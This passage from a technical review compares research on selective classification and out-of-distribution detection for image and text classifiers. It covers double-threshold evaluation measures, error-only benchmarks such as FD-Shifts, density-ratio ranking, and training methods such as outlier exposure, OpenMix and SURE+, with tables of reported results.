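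Li and colleagues prove that neither measure can be worse than its single-score counterpart. A system with two thresholds can set one so low that every image passes, which leaves an ordinary rule with one threshold. The search over pairs therefore includes every single-threshold rule for either score, so the best pair cannot be worse than the best single threshold, even if the second score consists of random numbers.

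An improvement in DS-F1 or DS-AURC is thus not evidence that a second threshold would help in deployment, where nobody knows the correct answers in advance. In the row that pairs the MSP with itself, the second score adds no information, yet the AURC still falls slightly, from 368.07 to 367.56 on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. The gains from ViM and KNN are much larger, so they probably reflect real information, but the measure cannot show how much of it a deployed system could use.

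One comparison in the paper also conflicts with the definitions. A system answers only if an image passes both tests, so swapping the roles of the two scores should make no difference. However, the reported DS-F1 for near-OOD data is 67.46 with the MSP as the confidence score and ViM as the outlier score, and 47.25 with the roles reversed. The second figure is also lower than the 67.42 that the MSP achieves alone, which the proof rules out. The calculation must have treated the two roles differently. Li and colleagues conclude from this comparison that ViM is a poor confidence score, but the earlier measurements by Xia and Bouganis, in which ViM let through 78% of errors, are better evidence for this.

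#### Fixing the thresholds beforehand

In a more realistic check, Li and colleagues chose thresholds for the MSP and ReAct on a validation set of CIFAR-100 images, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. They then applied the same thresholds to CIFAR-100 test images, with handwritten digits from MNIST as outliers. The last column shows what each rule could have achieved with thresholds chosen on the test data.

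| Rule | F1 on validation data | F1 on test data, thresholds fixed beforehand | F1 on test data, thresholds chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| MSP and ReAct, two thresholds | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The two thresholds still beat the better single score by 1.1 points on a kind of outlier that was not used to choose them, which is better evidence than any DS-F1 value. Choosing the thresholds in hindsight would have added 5.9 points to the pair's result, so knowing where to put the thresholds mattered more than having a second one.

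The best thresholds also changed considerably. The best pair required an MSP of at least 0.927 on the validation data but only 0.371 on the test data. The best rule for the digits relied mostly on ReAct, while the best rule for the validation photographs used a strict confidence test. The check covered only one classifier, one pair of scores and one change of outliers, so it does not show how often a gain of this kind would persist.

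### Differences between the studies

The numbers from the four studies cannot be put in one ranking, because each study measured something different.

| Study | Classifiers | How the measure treats errors and outliers | Range it averages over | Use of outliers before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis, 2022 | Convolutional networks on ImageNet-200 | Separately | None: 95% of correct ID answers accepted | None for SIRC |
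| Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, BiT ResNet-101 on ImageNet | An answered outlier counts three times as much as an error | Share of all inputs rejected | None, or unlabelled wild data |
| Franc and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Equal weight on the ID error rate and the share of outliers answered | Share of ID inputs answered | Up to half of each OOD dataset, for POSCOD |
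| Li and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, DeiT-B on ImageNet | An answered outlier counts the same as an error | Share of ID inputs answered | Validation outliers, to choose each method's settings |

The number of outliers in the test affects some of these measures and not others. Suppose a system correctly classifies 8,000 ID images, rejects the other ID images and accepts 20% of outliers. Under the definition used by Li and colleagues, its risk is 11% if the test contains 5,000 outliers and 56% if it contains 50,000. The share of outliers accepted, which Franc and colleagues use, is 20% in both cases. The number of outliers probably explains why the MSP's AURC on CIFAR-100 is so much higher for far-OOD data than for near-OOD data, since its AUROC is almost the same for the two, at 79% and 81%.

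These differences can even reverse which of two rules does better. Narasimhan and colleagues found the plug-in rule with the residual better than the matching SIRC on five of the six outlier sets they used with CIFAR-100, and almost equal on the sixth. Li and colleagues found SIRC slightly better on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, although both studies used house numbers, scenes and textures. A heavier penalty on outliers favours a rule that gives the outlier score more influence. Narasimhan and colleagues also readjusted their formula for each rejection rate, as the theory requires, while Li and colleagues chose the settings of the methods they tested by AUROC for OOD detection, which does not account for wrong labels.

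The results for the plug-in rule with the L1 norm suggest that the scale of the second score also differed, so the two implementations of the formula gave the outlier term very different weights. In the retest, the rule's AURC on CIFAR-100 was 202.61 for near-OOD data and 368.10 for far-OOD data. These values are almost exactly the same as the MSP's, so the L1 norm can hardly have affected the order of the images. In the earlier study, adding the same score had reduced the area on house numbers from 0.307 to 0.223.

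A direct comparison of the additive rule with a pair of thresholds would use the same two scores in both systems and fix every setting before the test. The main experiments in these studies do not include one. Franc and colleagues compared single-threshold formulas, and the fixed-threshold check by Li and colleagues compared two thresholds only with MSP alone and ReAct alone. In theory, the additive rule is better when e(x) and g(x) are exact, but how the two systems compare when these are ordinary estimates remains an open question.

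## Benchmarks and theory that count only wrong answers as failures

The outliers in those image experiments belonged to none of the classifier's classes, so any label it gave them was wrong. In practice, an unfamiliar input may still show a known class, as the cat in snow does, and if the classifier labels it correctly, rejecting it discards a correct answer. Several researchers therefore argue that a system should abstain only when its answer is likely to be wrong, however unfamiliar the input is.

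Under semantic shift, the input's class is missing from the training data, so any answer is wrong and counts as a failure under both this view and the joint objective. Under covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed, so an answer can be right, and only the joint objective penalises a right answer to such an outlier.

### Known classes in new conditions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brighten the CIFAR-10 test photographs to show that detecting outliers differs from detecting wrong answers. Their classifier labels 94% of the original photographs correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. It still recognises one of the cats at a factor of 4, yet it mislabels a frog in an unaltered photograph. If brightened photographs count as outliers, a perfect OOD detector rejects the correctly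 labelled cat and accepts the mislabelled frog.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 original photographs and the same 1,000 brightened by a factor of 2. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened photographs, although the classifier would have labelled 804 of them correctly. It accepts all the originals, including 63 that the classifier gets wrong. The detector therefore catches 196 of the classifier's 259 errors, or 76%, and only 20% of its rejections prevent an error.

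Guérin and colleagues measured these two percentages for a perfect detector, which they could simulate because they knew the source of every image. Their 54 scenarios combined three ID datasets, nine sets of outliers for each, and two networks. The outliers were images of new classes, images that were brighter, blurred or coarser, and adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier fail. With new classes, every rejection prevented an error, but in most scenarios the detector missed more than 7% of all errors. With the other two kinds of outlier, it missed more errors and discarded many correct answers. The percentages depend on the mix of images. For example, adding outliers from new classes would lower the share of missed errors, because the perfect detector catches all of the added ones.

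Results for OOD detection can also be a poor guide to which detector catches the most errors. Outside-the-Box caught the most errors of the six existing detectors that Guérin and colleagues compared, but not the most outliers. It draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input that falls outside them. Leaving out training images that the classifier misclassifies made the boxes tighter and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that prevented an error stayed at about 68%. There would be no reason to leave those images out for OOD detection, since they come from the training distribution.

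Another argument for counting errors is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. Nobody can say at what brightness a photograph stops being in-distribution, but anyone with the true label can check whether the classifier's answer is right. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that this test also has limits, because a picture of a dog can be so corrupted that "dog" is no longer clearly the correct label.

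### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, built a large benchmark on the same principle. They object that most papers on OOD detection promise to catch a classifier's failures but then test whether a score identifies outliers. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, labels each test image by whether the classifier got it wrong. It covers six image datasets and several degrees of unfamiliarity:

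- images from the training distribution
- known classes in changed conditions, such as noise, blur, a new hospital or a new camera location
- unseen subclasses of known classes, such as a new breed of ape for a classifier of apes and bears
- new classes, either related to the training classes or entirely different from them.

The methods came from four fields whose researchers had rarely compared results, and included the MSP, scores designed for OOD detection and networks trained to predict their own errors. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance is called MDS in the image experiments.

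| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers as new classes | 456 | 452 | 470 |

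The two scores from OOD detection beat the MSP mainly on new classes. On known classes in new conditions, the Mahalanobis distance does much worse, probably because it gives unfamiliar images low confidence even when the classifier labels them correctly. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beats the softmax baselines across the whole range. These baselines are the MSP and a version that averages the softmax probabilities over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off.

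The researchers also describe the baselines as best or close to best on every test without new classes, which is generous for the tissue samples. With a smaller convolutional network and no shift, the AURC on those samples was 10.1 for the MSP and 6.9 for the averaged version. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to predict the probability of the true label, reached 5.0, and Deep Gamblers reached 4.1. Results on this dataset varied so much that they averaged ten runs instead of the usual five.

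The tests with new classes leave out ID images that the classifier mislabels. Jaeger and colleagues explain that the usual protocol for OOD detection rewards a score for accepting these errors, while counting them as failures would draw attention away from the new classes. But without these images, the tests don't measure the MSP's main strength, which is catching such errors. The benchmark therefore shows how scores handle each source of error separately, but not how they handle ID errors and new classes together.

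Counting the classifier's errors can also reverse a comparison between methods. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the averaged MSP for separating errors from correct answers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But its AURC was worse on both (72.7 compared with 67.0 on CIFAR-100), because averaging reduced the number of errors the classifier made.

Rounding can also make softmax scores worse at detecting errors. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class classifier has an MSP of exactly 1 whether its logits differ by 18 or by 30, so the MSP cannot rank the two inputs. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the transformer's predictions and reduced its AUROC for detecting errors from 95% to 86%. Some published comparisons may therefore have understated the baseline, although using 64-bit arithmetic largely prevents the problem. Two measures intended to separate the reasons for uncertainty also did not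 do so. Disagreement between the 50 runs should indicate unfamiliar inputs, and the average uncertainty within each run should indicate ambiguous ones, but disagreement had no consistent advantage on shifted data.

### Testing all errors together

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* goes further than FD-Shifts by mixing ID images, new classes and changed conditions in the same tests. Coverage here is the share of all these inputs that the system answers. The paper treats OOD detection as a weaker form of the same task because OOD detection does not catch errors on ID images.

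It also identifies a weakness in the MSP. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant changes none of its labels, but it can change how the MSP ranks inputs. Suppose one input has logits of 5, 4 and 0, and another has 5, 3.8 and 3.8. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.62, so the first seems safer. If the logits were five times as large, the MSPs would be 0.993 and 0.995, and the second would seem safer. The scale of the logits varies between classifiers, and no scale is the natural one.

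The paper therefore proposes the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, as a score. The margins in the example are 1 and 1.2, so the second input ranks higher at any scale. A variant of the score first converts each logit into a distance from the boundary of its class. The researchers tested both versions on EVA, an accurate ImageNet classifier, with a mixture of ImageNet photographs and new classes. With the two margins and a nearest-neighbour score, the error rate fell as the system answered fewer inputs, as it should. With the other scores, including the MSP, the error rate rose sharply when the system answered only its most confident inputs, almost to the rate for answering everything. A very strict MSP threshold would have given little protection in this test.

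### Ranking inputs by the odds of an error

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best ranking for a system when only wrong answers count as failures. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the best test for deciding between two hypotheses. Among tests that wrongly reject the first hypothesis equally often, the one that wrongly accepts it least often compares the observation's density under the two hypotheses. In Heng and Soh's case, the hypotheses are that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong.

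Let p_c(x) be the density of x among inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and p_w(x) its density among inputs that it labels wrongly. At any coverage, answering only when p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a threshold gives the lowest error rate among the answers. Both densities include every kind of input the system receives. A mislabelled ID image and an aeroplane both count towards p_w, and a correctly labelled cat in snow counts towards p_c, so the theory requires no separate OOD distribution.

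#### How this relates to the joint rule

Suppose first that every OOD input is an error, as with new classes. Let k now stand for the number of outliers per ID input. The ratio of wrong to correct answers at x is then

[e(x) + k g(x)] / [1 − e(x)].

The numerator adds ID errors to outliers, and the denominator contains the correct ID answers. This ratio equals p_w(x)/p_c(x) multiplied by a constant, so it gives the same ranking with the order reversed. If t is the highest error probability at which the system should still answer, the ratio may be at most t/(1 − t). Rearranging gives the rule:

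reject x when e(x) + (1 − t) k g(x) > t.

The boundary is again a straight line in e(x) and g(x). The rule is the same as the cost-based rule of Franc and colleagues when any wrong answer costs 1 and any rejection costs t.

The weight on g(x) changes with t, but the ratio does not contain t, so one score is enough for every threshold. The score does not have to change with the required coverage, as it did in some other formulations, because coverage now includes all inputs and every wrong answer counts equally, whatever its source. The ranking still depends on how common outliers are. With one outlier per ID input, the ratio is 0.31 for input A from the earlier worked example and 0.41 for input D, so A is safer to answer. With one outlier per ten ID inputs, the ratios are 0.26 and 0.12, so D is safer.

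The two views separate when the classifier answers some OOD inputs correctly. Let w(x) be the probability that its answer to an OOD input at x is wrong. The ratio becomes

[e(x) + k g(x) w(x)] / [1 − e(x) + k g(x)(1 − w(x))].

If w(x) is 1, this is the previous formula. In the standard definition of covariate shift, how common each input is can change, but the true label probabilities at each x stay the same, so w(x) equals e(x). The factor 1 + k g(x) then cancels, leaving e(x)/[1 − e(x)], which ranks inputs as Chow's rule does. Suppose the cat in snow has e(x) = 0.05 and g(x) = 5, and k is 1. The ratio is 5.3 if all outliers are errors but only 0.05 under covariate shift. So in theory, an unfamiliar appearance alone is no reason to reject the photograph. This assumes that e(x) is known, but where g(x) is high there are few training examples to estimate it from.

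#### Estimating the ratio

Heng and Soh prove that the MSP gives the best ranking if it equals the true probability of a correct answer. This equality has to hold for the inputs met in use, including any outliers, so an aeroplane with an MSP of 0.95 violates the condition. If the two most likely labels also have almost all the probability, the margin is approximately optimal too.

To rely less on the softmax probabilities, the researchers adapted two distance scores from OOD detection. They divide the labelled training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Δ-KNN compares the distances from a new image to its nearest neighbours in the two groups. For example, an image at a distance of 2 from correctly classified images and 6 from misclassified ones scores log(6/2), or 1.10, while an image at distances of 3 and 2 scores −0.41. Δ-MDS makes the same comparison using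 Mahalanobis distances. Either score can be added to the margin.

The table gives the AURC as a percentage. The first two columns of results average the scores on ImageNet alone and on ImageNet mixed with newly collected photographs, sketches or corrupted images. CLIP is a model that matches images to written descriptions. The last column is for a language model that rates customer reviews, some written by users who were not in the training data.

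| Score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | DistilBERT, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 11.5 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| Energy | 24.8 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| SIRC, MSP with L1 norm | 19.1 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 13.1 | 5.6 | 21.3 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.3 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Margin | 7.4 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 6.4 | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 6.5 | 3.9 | 13.9 |

Comparing an image with both groups works better than measuring its distance from the training data in general. For CLIP, changing from KNN to Δ-KNN nearly halves the AURC. On images, however, the margin does about as well as Δ-KNN without using any training data. It accounts for most of the improvement over the MSP, and adding a distance score gives a smaller further improvement. On the reviews, the best combination, Δ-MDS with the MSP, reduces the AURC only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

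The distance scores also need labelled data. On ImageNet alone, with roughly one labelled image per class, Δ-KNN plus the margin had an AURC of 4.81%, compared with 4.83% for the margin alone. With the whole training set, the combined score's AURC fell to 3.98%.

In theory p_w includes errors on shifted inputs, but Heng and Soh estimate it only from mislabelled training images. An outlier far from both groups, at distances of 20 and 21, would score 0.05 and rank above the ambiguous image that scored −0.41, even if the classifier were certain to get the outlier wrong. Heng and Soh report that their methods also did best in a test with new classes, so such cases evidently did not dominate there. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because training errors need not resemble the errors that a new shift causes.

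### Replies to the errors-only view

A benchmark can count errors because its images have labels, but a deployed system usually has no labels for a new kind of input. This gives OOD detection a practical advantage, because an engineer can estimate the density ratio from unlabelled inputs under certain assumptions, as the methods for wild data show. To estimate the classifier's error rate on those inputs, someone has to label a sample of them or assume that the old relationship between inputs and labels still holds.

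According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that holds under any shift needs either assumptions about the data or permission to abstain on some inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues allowed abstention. In a related approach called testable distribution shift, the system may instead refuse an entire set of test inputs.

Confidence scores also become less reliable as inputs change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared the accuracy of selective classifiers at each level of coverage with the best accuracy any ranking could achieve. The tests used artificial data, where this gap widened as inputs shifted further from the training data, and tissue images from a hospital system absent from training. Under a strong shift, the classifiers no longer answered the easy inputs first and became confident in wrong answers. The paper recommends combining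 selective classification with a more robust ranking or a separate safeguard that detects shifts. On this advice, even a user who cares only about errors may need a way to detect unfamiliar data.

Such a safeguard can judge many inputs together. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) sets a confidence threshold on ID data and calculates a minimum coverage that should hold with high probability as long as the data distribution stays the same. If that minimum is 90% and the system answers only 70% of the latest thousand inputs, the drop suggests that the data have changed. Detecting it requires no labels. However, a stream of aeroplanes that all receive a high MSP would not lower the coverage, so this check can miss the confident errors that matter most.

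Some users also have reasons to flag unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels correctly. If a hospital installs a new scanner, its staff may want every image from the scanner flagged until the classifier has been validated on such images. The first few diagnoses may all be right, but the hospital has no evidence yet that later ones will be. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label is appropriate for anomaly detection, where the system has no class labels to predict. The joint objective suits the hospital because its fixed penalty for answering an outlier can represent the risk of relying on an untested system.

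### The argument that OOD detectors answer the wrong questions

Even for users who want outliers flagged, a classifier's own scores may not be the right tool. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept detection as a legitimate goal but argue that the usual methods don't measure the probability that an input came from another distribution. A softmax score measures uncertainty about which known label is correct, and a feature score measures whether the network's internal features are unusual.

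A classifier can be uncertain about ID images and confident about outliers. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes a classifier uncertain even though the photographs are ID. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%. In other tests, where classifiers gave confident answers to outliers, logit scores from 14 ImageNet classifiers accepted more than 60% of outliers on average, at thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images.

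Whether accepting an outlier counts as a failure depends on the goal. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its uncertainty scores led them to accept more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, and they counted these as missed outliers. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of these examples correctly. If only wrong answers count as failures, it was right to accept the ones it answered correctly.

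Feature scores fail for two other reasons. First, the classifier may never have learned the features that distinguish outliers. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks labelled 95% of images correctly but gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 54%. Second, irrelevant features may obscure the useful ones. Selecting the best features using the outliers themselves raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but features chosen for one set of outliers worked worse on others.

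Li, Lu and colleagues estimated how much error no feature score could avoid by training a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features and treating its remaining error as irreducible. For ImageNet and a difficult set of new classes, this error was above 5% even with a very large network trained on internet images. A more flexible classifier might have separated the features better, so the experiment does not show that this error is irreducible. It still supports the claim that larger networks improve only slowly on such outliers.

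The paper also examines common remedies, and finds that each has a similar gap between what it measures and what detection requires:

- Adding the MSP to the Mahalanobis distance helped on some datasets and networks but had no consistent advantage over either score alone.
- Bayesian methods and groups of networks measure uncertainty about the classifier itself, which shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited ID data it would vanish, although outliers would still exist.
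- An additional "other" class works only for outliers like those in training. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines that had seen cups and skyscrapers as "other" detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- A model of the ID density lacks the other half of the density ratio, which is where outliers occur.

Better knowledge of the ID data can give worse detection, as a one-dimensional example shows. ID inputs have a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0, and outliers have one of the same width centred on 2. Ranking inputs by the true ID density treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although outliers are far more common at 2. This ranking has an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model of the ID data, centred far to the left, assigns lower density to higher values. It therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio, which gives an AUROC of 92%.

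Li, Lu and colleagues agree with the researchers who count only errors that label uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities, but they draw a different conclusion. Jaeger and Guérin and their colleagues would change what the tests measure, whereas Li, Lu and colleagues would develop methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Learning theory still limits what such methods can learn from ID data.

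They also ask designers to decide first whether a system should detect unfamiliar inputs or handle them correctly, because training for one can harm the other. For many mild covariate shifts, such as noisy images or a different hospital, they consider correct answers more useful than warnings. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give all labels equal probability on a sample of outliers, improved detection of most new classes in their tests on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on known classes in changed conditions by more than 10%.

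## Training experiments: whether learning one kind of rejection harms the other

Most of the experiments so far compared ways of scoring inputs with an already trained network. How the network is trained matters too, as the side effect of outlier exposure on accuracy showed. Training a network to spot outliers might also make it worse at spotting its own errors, and vice versa.

A single training method that improves both kinds of rejection would show that a gain in one does not always worsen the other. Experiments cannot easily prove that a conflict is unavoidable, because an untried method might succeed where others have failed. If the conflict comes from a particular loss or dataset, for example, a better method can remove it.

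### Two ways to train on outliers

Outlier exposure also trains the network on auxiliary outliers, which are images that belong to none of the classes. It adds a term to the usual training loss, weighted by λ, that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the network's probabilities for these images are from equal probabilities for every label. In a cat-and-dog classifier, an aeroplane image given probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 adds nothing to the loss, while one given 0.95 and 0.05 adds 0.83λ.

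After this training, the aeroplane and the blurred animal should both have a low MSP, so one threshold could reject both. The loss even leads to the linear form of the best joint rule. With k classes, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when

MSP = [1 − e(x) + λg(x)/k] / [1 + λg(x)],

where g(x) is the density ratio for the auxiliary outliers. With two classes and λ = 0.5, an input with e(x) = 0.05 has an MSP of 0.95 if g(x) is 0 and 0.68 if g(x) is 3. Rejecting x when the MSP is below 1 − t is the same as rejecting it when

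e(x) + λ(1 − 1/k − t) g(x) > t.

If the outliers met in deployment resemble the auxiliary ones, this single score therefore reflects both reasons for abstaining. For ID images that no outlier resembles, g(x) is 0 and the MSP is still 1 − e(x), so the ranking of errors there should not change. If outlier exposure harms error detection on such images, the cause must be limited data, the network or the training procedure, not the loss.

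The other approach adds a reject class, an extra label for the auxiliary outliers. The correct label for the aeroplane is then "other", so the network no longer has to give cat and dog equal probabilities to show that neither fits.

### Outlier exposure and missed errors

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) made an early comparison of both abilities in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five related classes, such as five kinds of flower. They used two classes from each group as ID data and the other three as near-OOD data. For far-OOD data, they used house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise. A larger version used ImageNet.

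Kim and colleagues compared the MSP with ten methods, two designed to catch errors and five to catch outliers. The methods for catching errors did not do well on outliers, and popular methods for catching outliers could make error detection worse. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks gave the best overall results but left room for improvement on outliers.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. Several of the OOD methods, including ReAct, leave the network unchanged and only score its outputs differently. The researchers also chose the OOD methods' settings based on outlier detection performance, so some of the harm to error detection may come from those settings.

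In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested outlier exposure more directly. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 300,000 random images that showed no CIFAR class as auxiliary outliers. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Each threshold accepts 95% of the images that the system should accept, and the columns show the shares of errors and outliers that it also accepts. The outlier figures are averages over six datasets.

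| Training | Errors, ResNet-110 | Errors, WideResNet | Errors, DenseNet | Outliers, ResNet-110 | Outliers, WideResNet | Outliers, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% | 30% | 39% | 52% | 41% | 49% |
| Outlier exposure | 47% | 39% | 46% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| LogitNorm | 56% | 46% | 57% | 30% | 13% | 20% |
| FMFP | 39% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 27% | 35% |
| OpenMix | 40% | 22% | 34% | 40% | 17% | 33% |

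Outlier exposure removed most of the accepted outliers but increased the share of accepted errors for every network. LogitNorm, which keeps the overall size of the logits fixed during training to improve OOD detection, had a similar but larger side effect. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AURC by 16% to 32%. It lowered the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers by one to two percentage points, so the ranking of the images was worse. On CIFAR-10, that AUROC hardly changed for two of the three networks.

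By a rough estimate, outlier exposure reduces total mistakes once outliers exceed about 1% of inputs. The ordinary WideResNet mislabels 409 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If outlier exposure leaves that number unchanged, the system answers about 35 more of the mislabeled images but about 37 fewer of every 100 outliers. The estimate is rough because the error and outlier figures come from slightly different thresholds, and the outliers may be unusually easy to detect. One of the six outlier datasets is a resized version of LSUN, and Kim and colleagues found that poor resizing had left visible noise in its images. They measured an AUROC of 52% for the Mahalanobis distance with properly resized images and their own 40-class ID data, whereas published work had reported 98% on the poorly resized version.

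#### Why outlier exposure may hide errors

Zhu and colleagues explain the harm by measuring the features inside the network. They divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between classes. Outlier exposure lowered this ratio, so it packed each class more tightly relative to the gaps between classes. Wider gaps leave more room for outliers, but a cat image that the network mistakes for a dog lies within or close to the dog class, and tighter packing makes it harder to distinguish from real dogs.

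They also found that outlier exposure lowered the network's confidence in its correct answers. The AUROC results for CIFAR-100 suggest that confidence in errors did not fall correspondingly. If it had, the ranking would have stayed the same and the lower confidence would not have mattered. The measurements are consistent with tighter packing having caused the harm, but they do not prove it.

#### Replacing equal probabilities with a reject class

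Zhu and colleagues next changed what the network had to learn about the outliers. They assigned the outliers to a separate reject class, and they blended each one with an ID image to make it more like the images that the network misclassifies. Their method, OpenMix, combines the two changes. For example, if a blend is 70% an ID image of a cat and 30% an outlier image of an aeroplane, its label is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "reject". In use, the system's confidence is the highest probability among the original classes.

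The table gives the results for ResNet-110. AUROC measures how well the confidence score separates errors from correct answers.

| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | AURC × 1,000, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.9% | 73.3% | 89.1 |
| Reject class alone | 91.2% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 94.3 |
| Blends, with equal probabilities for the outlier's share | 87.1% | 82.5% | 72.6% | 99.9 |
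| OpenMix | 92.1% | 85.8% | 75.8% | 73.8 |

The reject class slightly improved the ranking, so training on outliers does not in itself make errors harder to find. Blends that kept the equal-probability target gave the worst ranking, which suggests that this target causes much of the harm. On CIFAR-100, however, the reject class lowered accuracy by almost two points and raised the AURC. OpenMix ranked errors there only slightly better than the reject class did, and its much lower AURC comes mostly from higher accuracy.

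OpenMix worked even with random noise as its source of outliers, although real images worked better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the blends fill regions between the classes where ordinary training provides few examples and the network tends to be overconfident. OpenMix also helped detect errors on known classes in changed conditions. On CIFAR-10 test images corrupted with severe noise, blur and similar changes, it raised the average AUROC from 73% with ordinary training to 80%.

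FMFP was designed to detect errors and uses no outliers. It looks for network settings at which small changes barely affect the training loss. FMFP and OpenMix each accepted fewer errors and fewer outliers than ordinary training did on all three networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison, so improving one ability need not harm the other. However, neither method rejected outliers nearly as well as outlier exposure did, so the two goals may still conflict when a designer seeks the best possible result on both.

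### CutMix and the choice of test

CutMix pastes a patch of one training photograph onto another and divides the label in proportion to the areas. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Yang Li and colleagues used it to illustrate the conflict. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with CutMix and another without it, and used MNIST digits as the outliers. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved OOD detection, but worsened AURC on ID images. When the researchers counted errors and outliers together, the model trained without CutMix did better on DS-F1 and DS-AURC, their measures for systems with two thresholds.

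The improvement on outliers depended on the test. For this illustration, the researchers detected outliers with KLM, a score that compares an image's softmax probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. Their wider tests with the MSP showed no trade-off between the two tasks, because CutMix did worse at both. It lowered the AUROC from 80.8% to 77.7% for near-OOD data and from 79.3% to 76.5% for far-OOD data. Its AURC on ID images was again worse, at 68.7 compared with 61.6 (times 1,000), though it varied considerably between runs.

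The result was different again with a detector whose second score was the distance to nearby training images. CutMix lowered the DS-AURC for far-OOD data from 334.68 to 312.48 but raised it for near-OOD data from 197.30 to 216.56. A study with one detector and one set of outliers can therefore find a conflict that another study would not.

### From SURE to SURE+

SURE approaches the problem from the other side. It is a combination of training methods intended mainly to improve accuracy and error detection:

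- RegMixup, which adds blends of two training images to the training data
- a cosine classifier, which compares only the directions of features and ignores their size
- a ranking loss, which encourages higher confidence on images that the network has more often labelled correctly during training
- SAM, which searches for settings at which small changes barely affect the loss
- SWA, which averages the network's weights from different stages of training.

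On CIFAR-100, SURE made the ResNet-18 better at finding errors and worse at finding outliers. The AURC on ID images fell from 61.6 to 44.6, while the AUROC for far-OOD data fell from 79.3% to 74.2%. Yang Li and colleagues then produced SURE+ through a series of changes to SURE, and each row of the table from the fourth onwards adds a change to the row above. The DS-AURC is multiplied by 1,000 and uses the MSP for both scores, which makes it almost the same as the ordinary AURC on ID images and outliers together.

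| Training | Accuracy | DS-AURC, near-OOD | DS-AURC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.32% | 202.38 | 367.56 |
| RegMixup alone | 79.35% | 184.32 | 398.83 |
| SURE | 80.55% | 199.05 | 393.25 |
| Remove the cosine classifier | 80.36% | 188.42 | 367.92 |
| Remove the ranking loss | 80.68% | 187.34 | 352.49 |
| Replace SWA with a moving average | 80.63% | 185.28 | 420.08 |
| Recompute the normalisation statistics | 80.54% | 183.61 | 355.63 |
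| Replace SAM with F-SAM, a refined version | 80.79% | 181.86 | 368.00 |
| Add RegPixMix (SURE+) | 81.66% | 173.45 | 314.04 |

The first two changes, removing the cosine classifier and the ranking loss, raised the AUROC for far-OOD data from 74.2% to 77.4% and left the AURC on ID images about the same (44.6 before and 43.7 after). On this dataset, the two components had made outliers harder to detect without making errors easier to detect.

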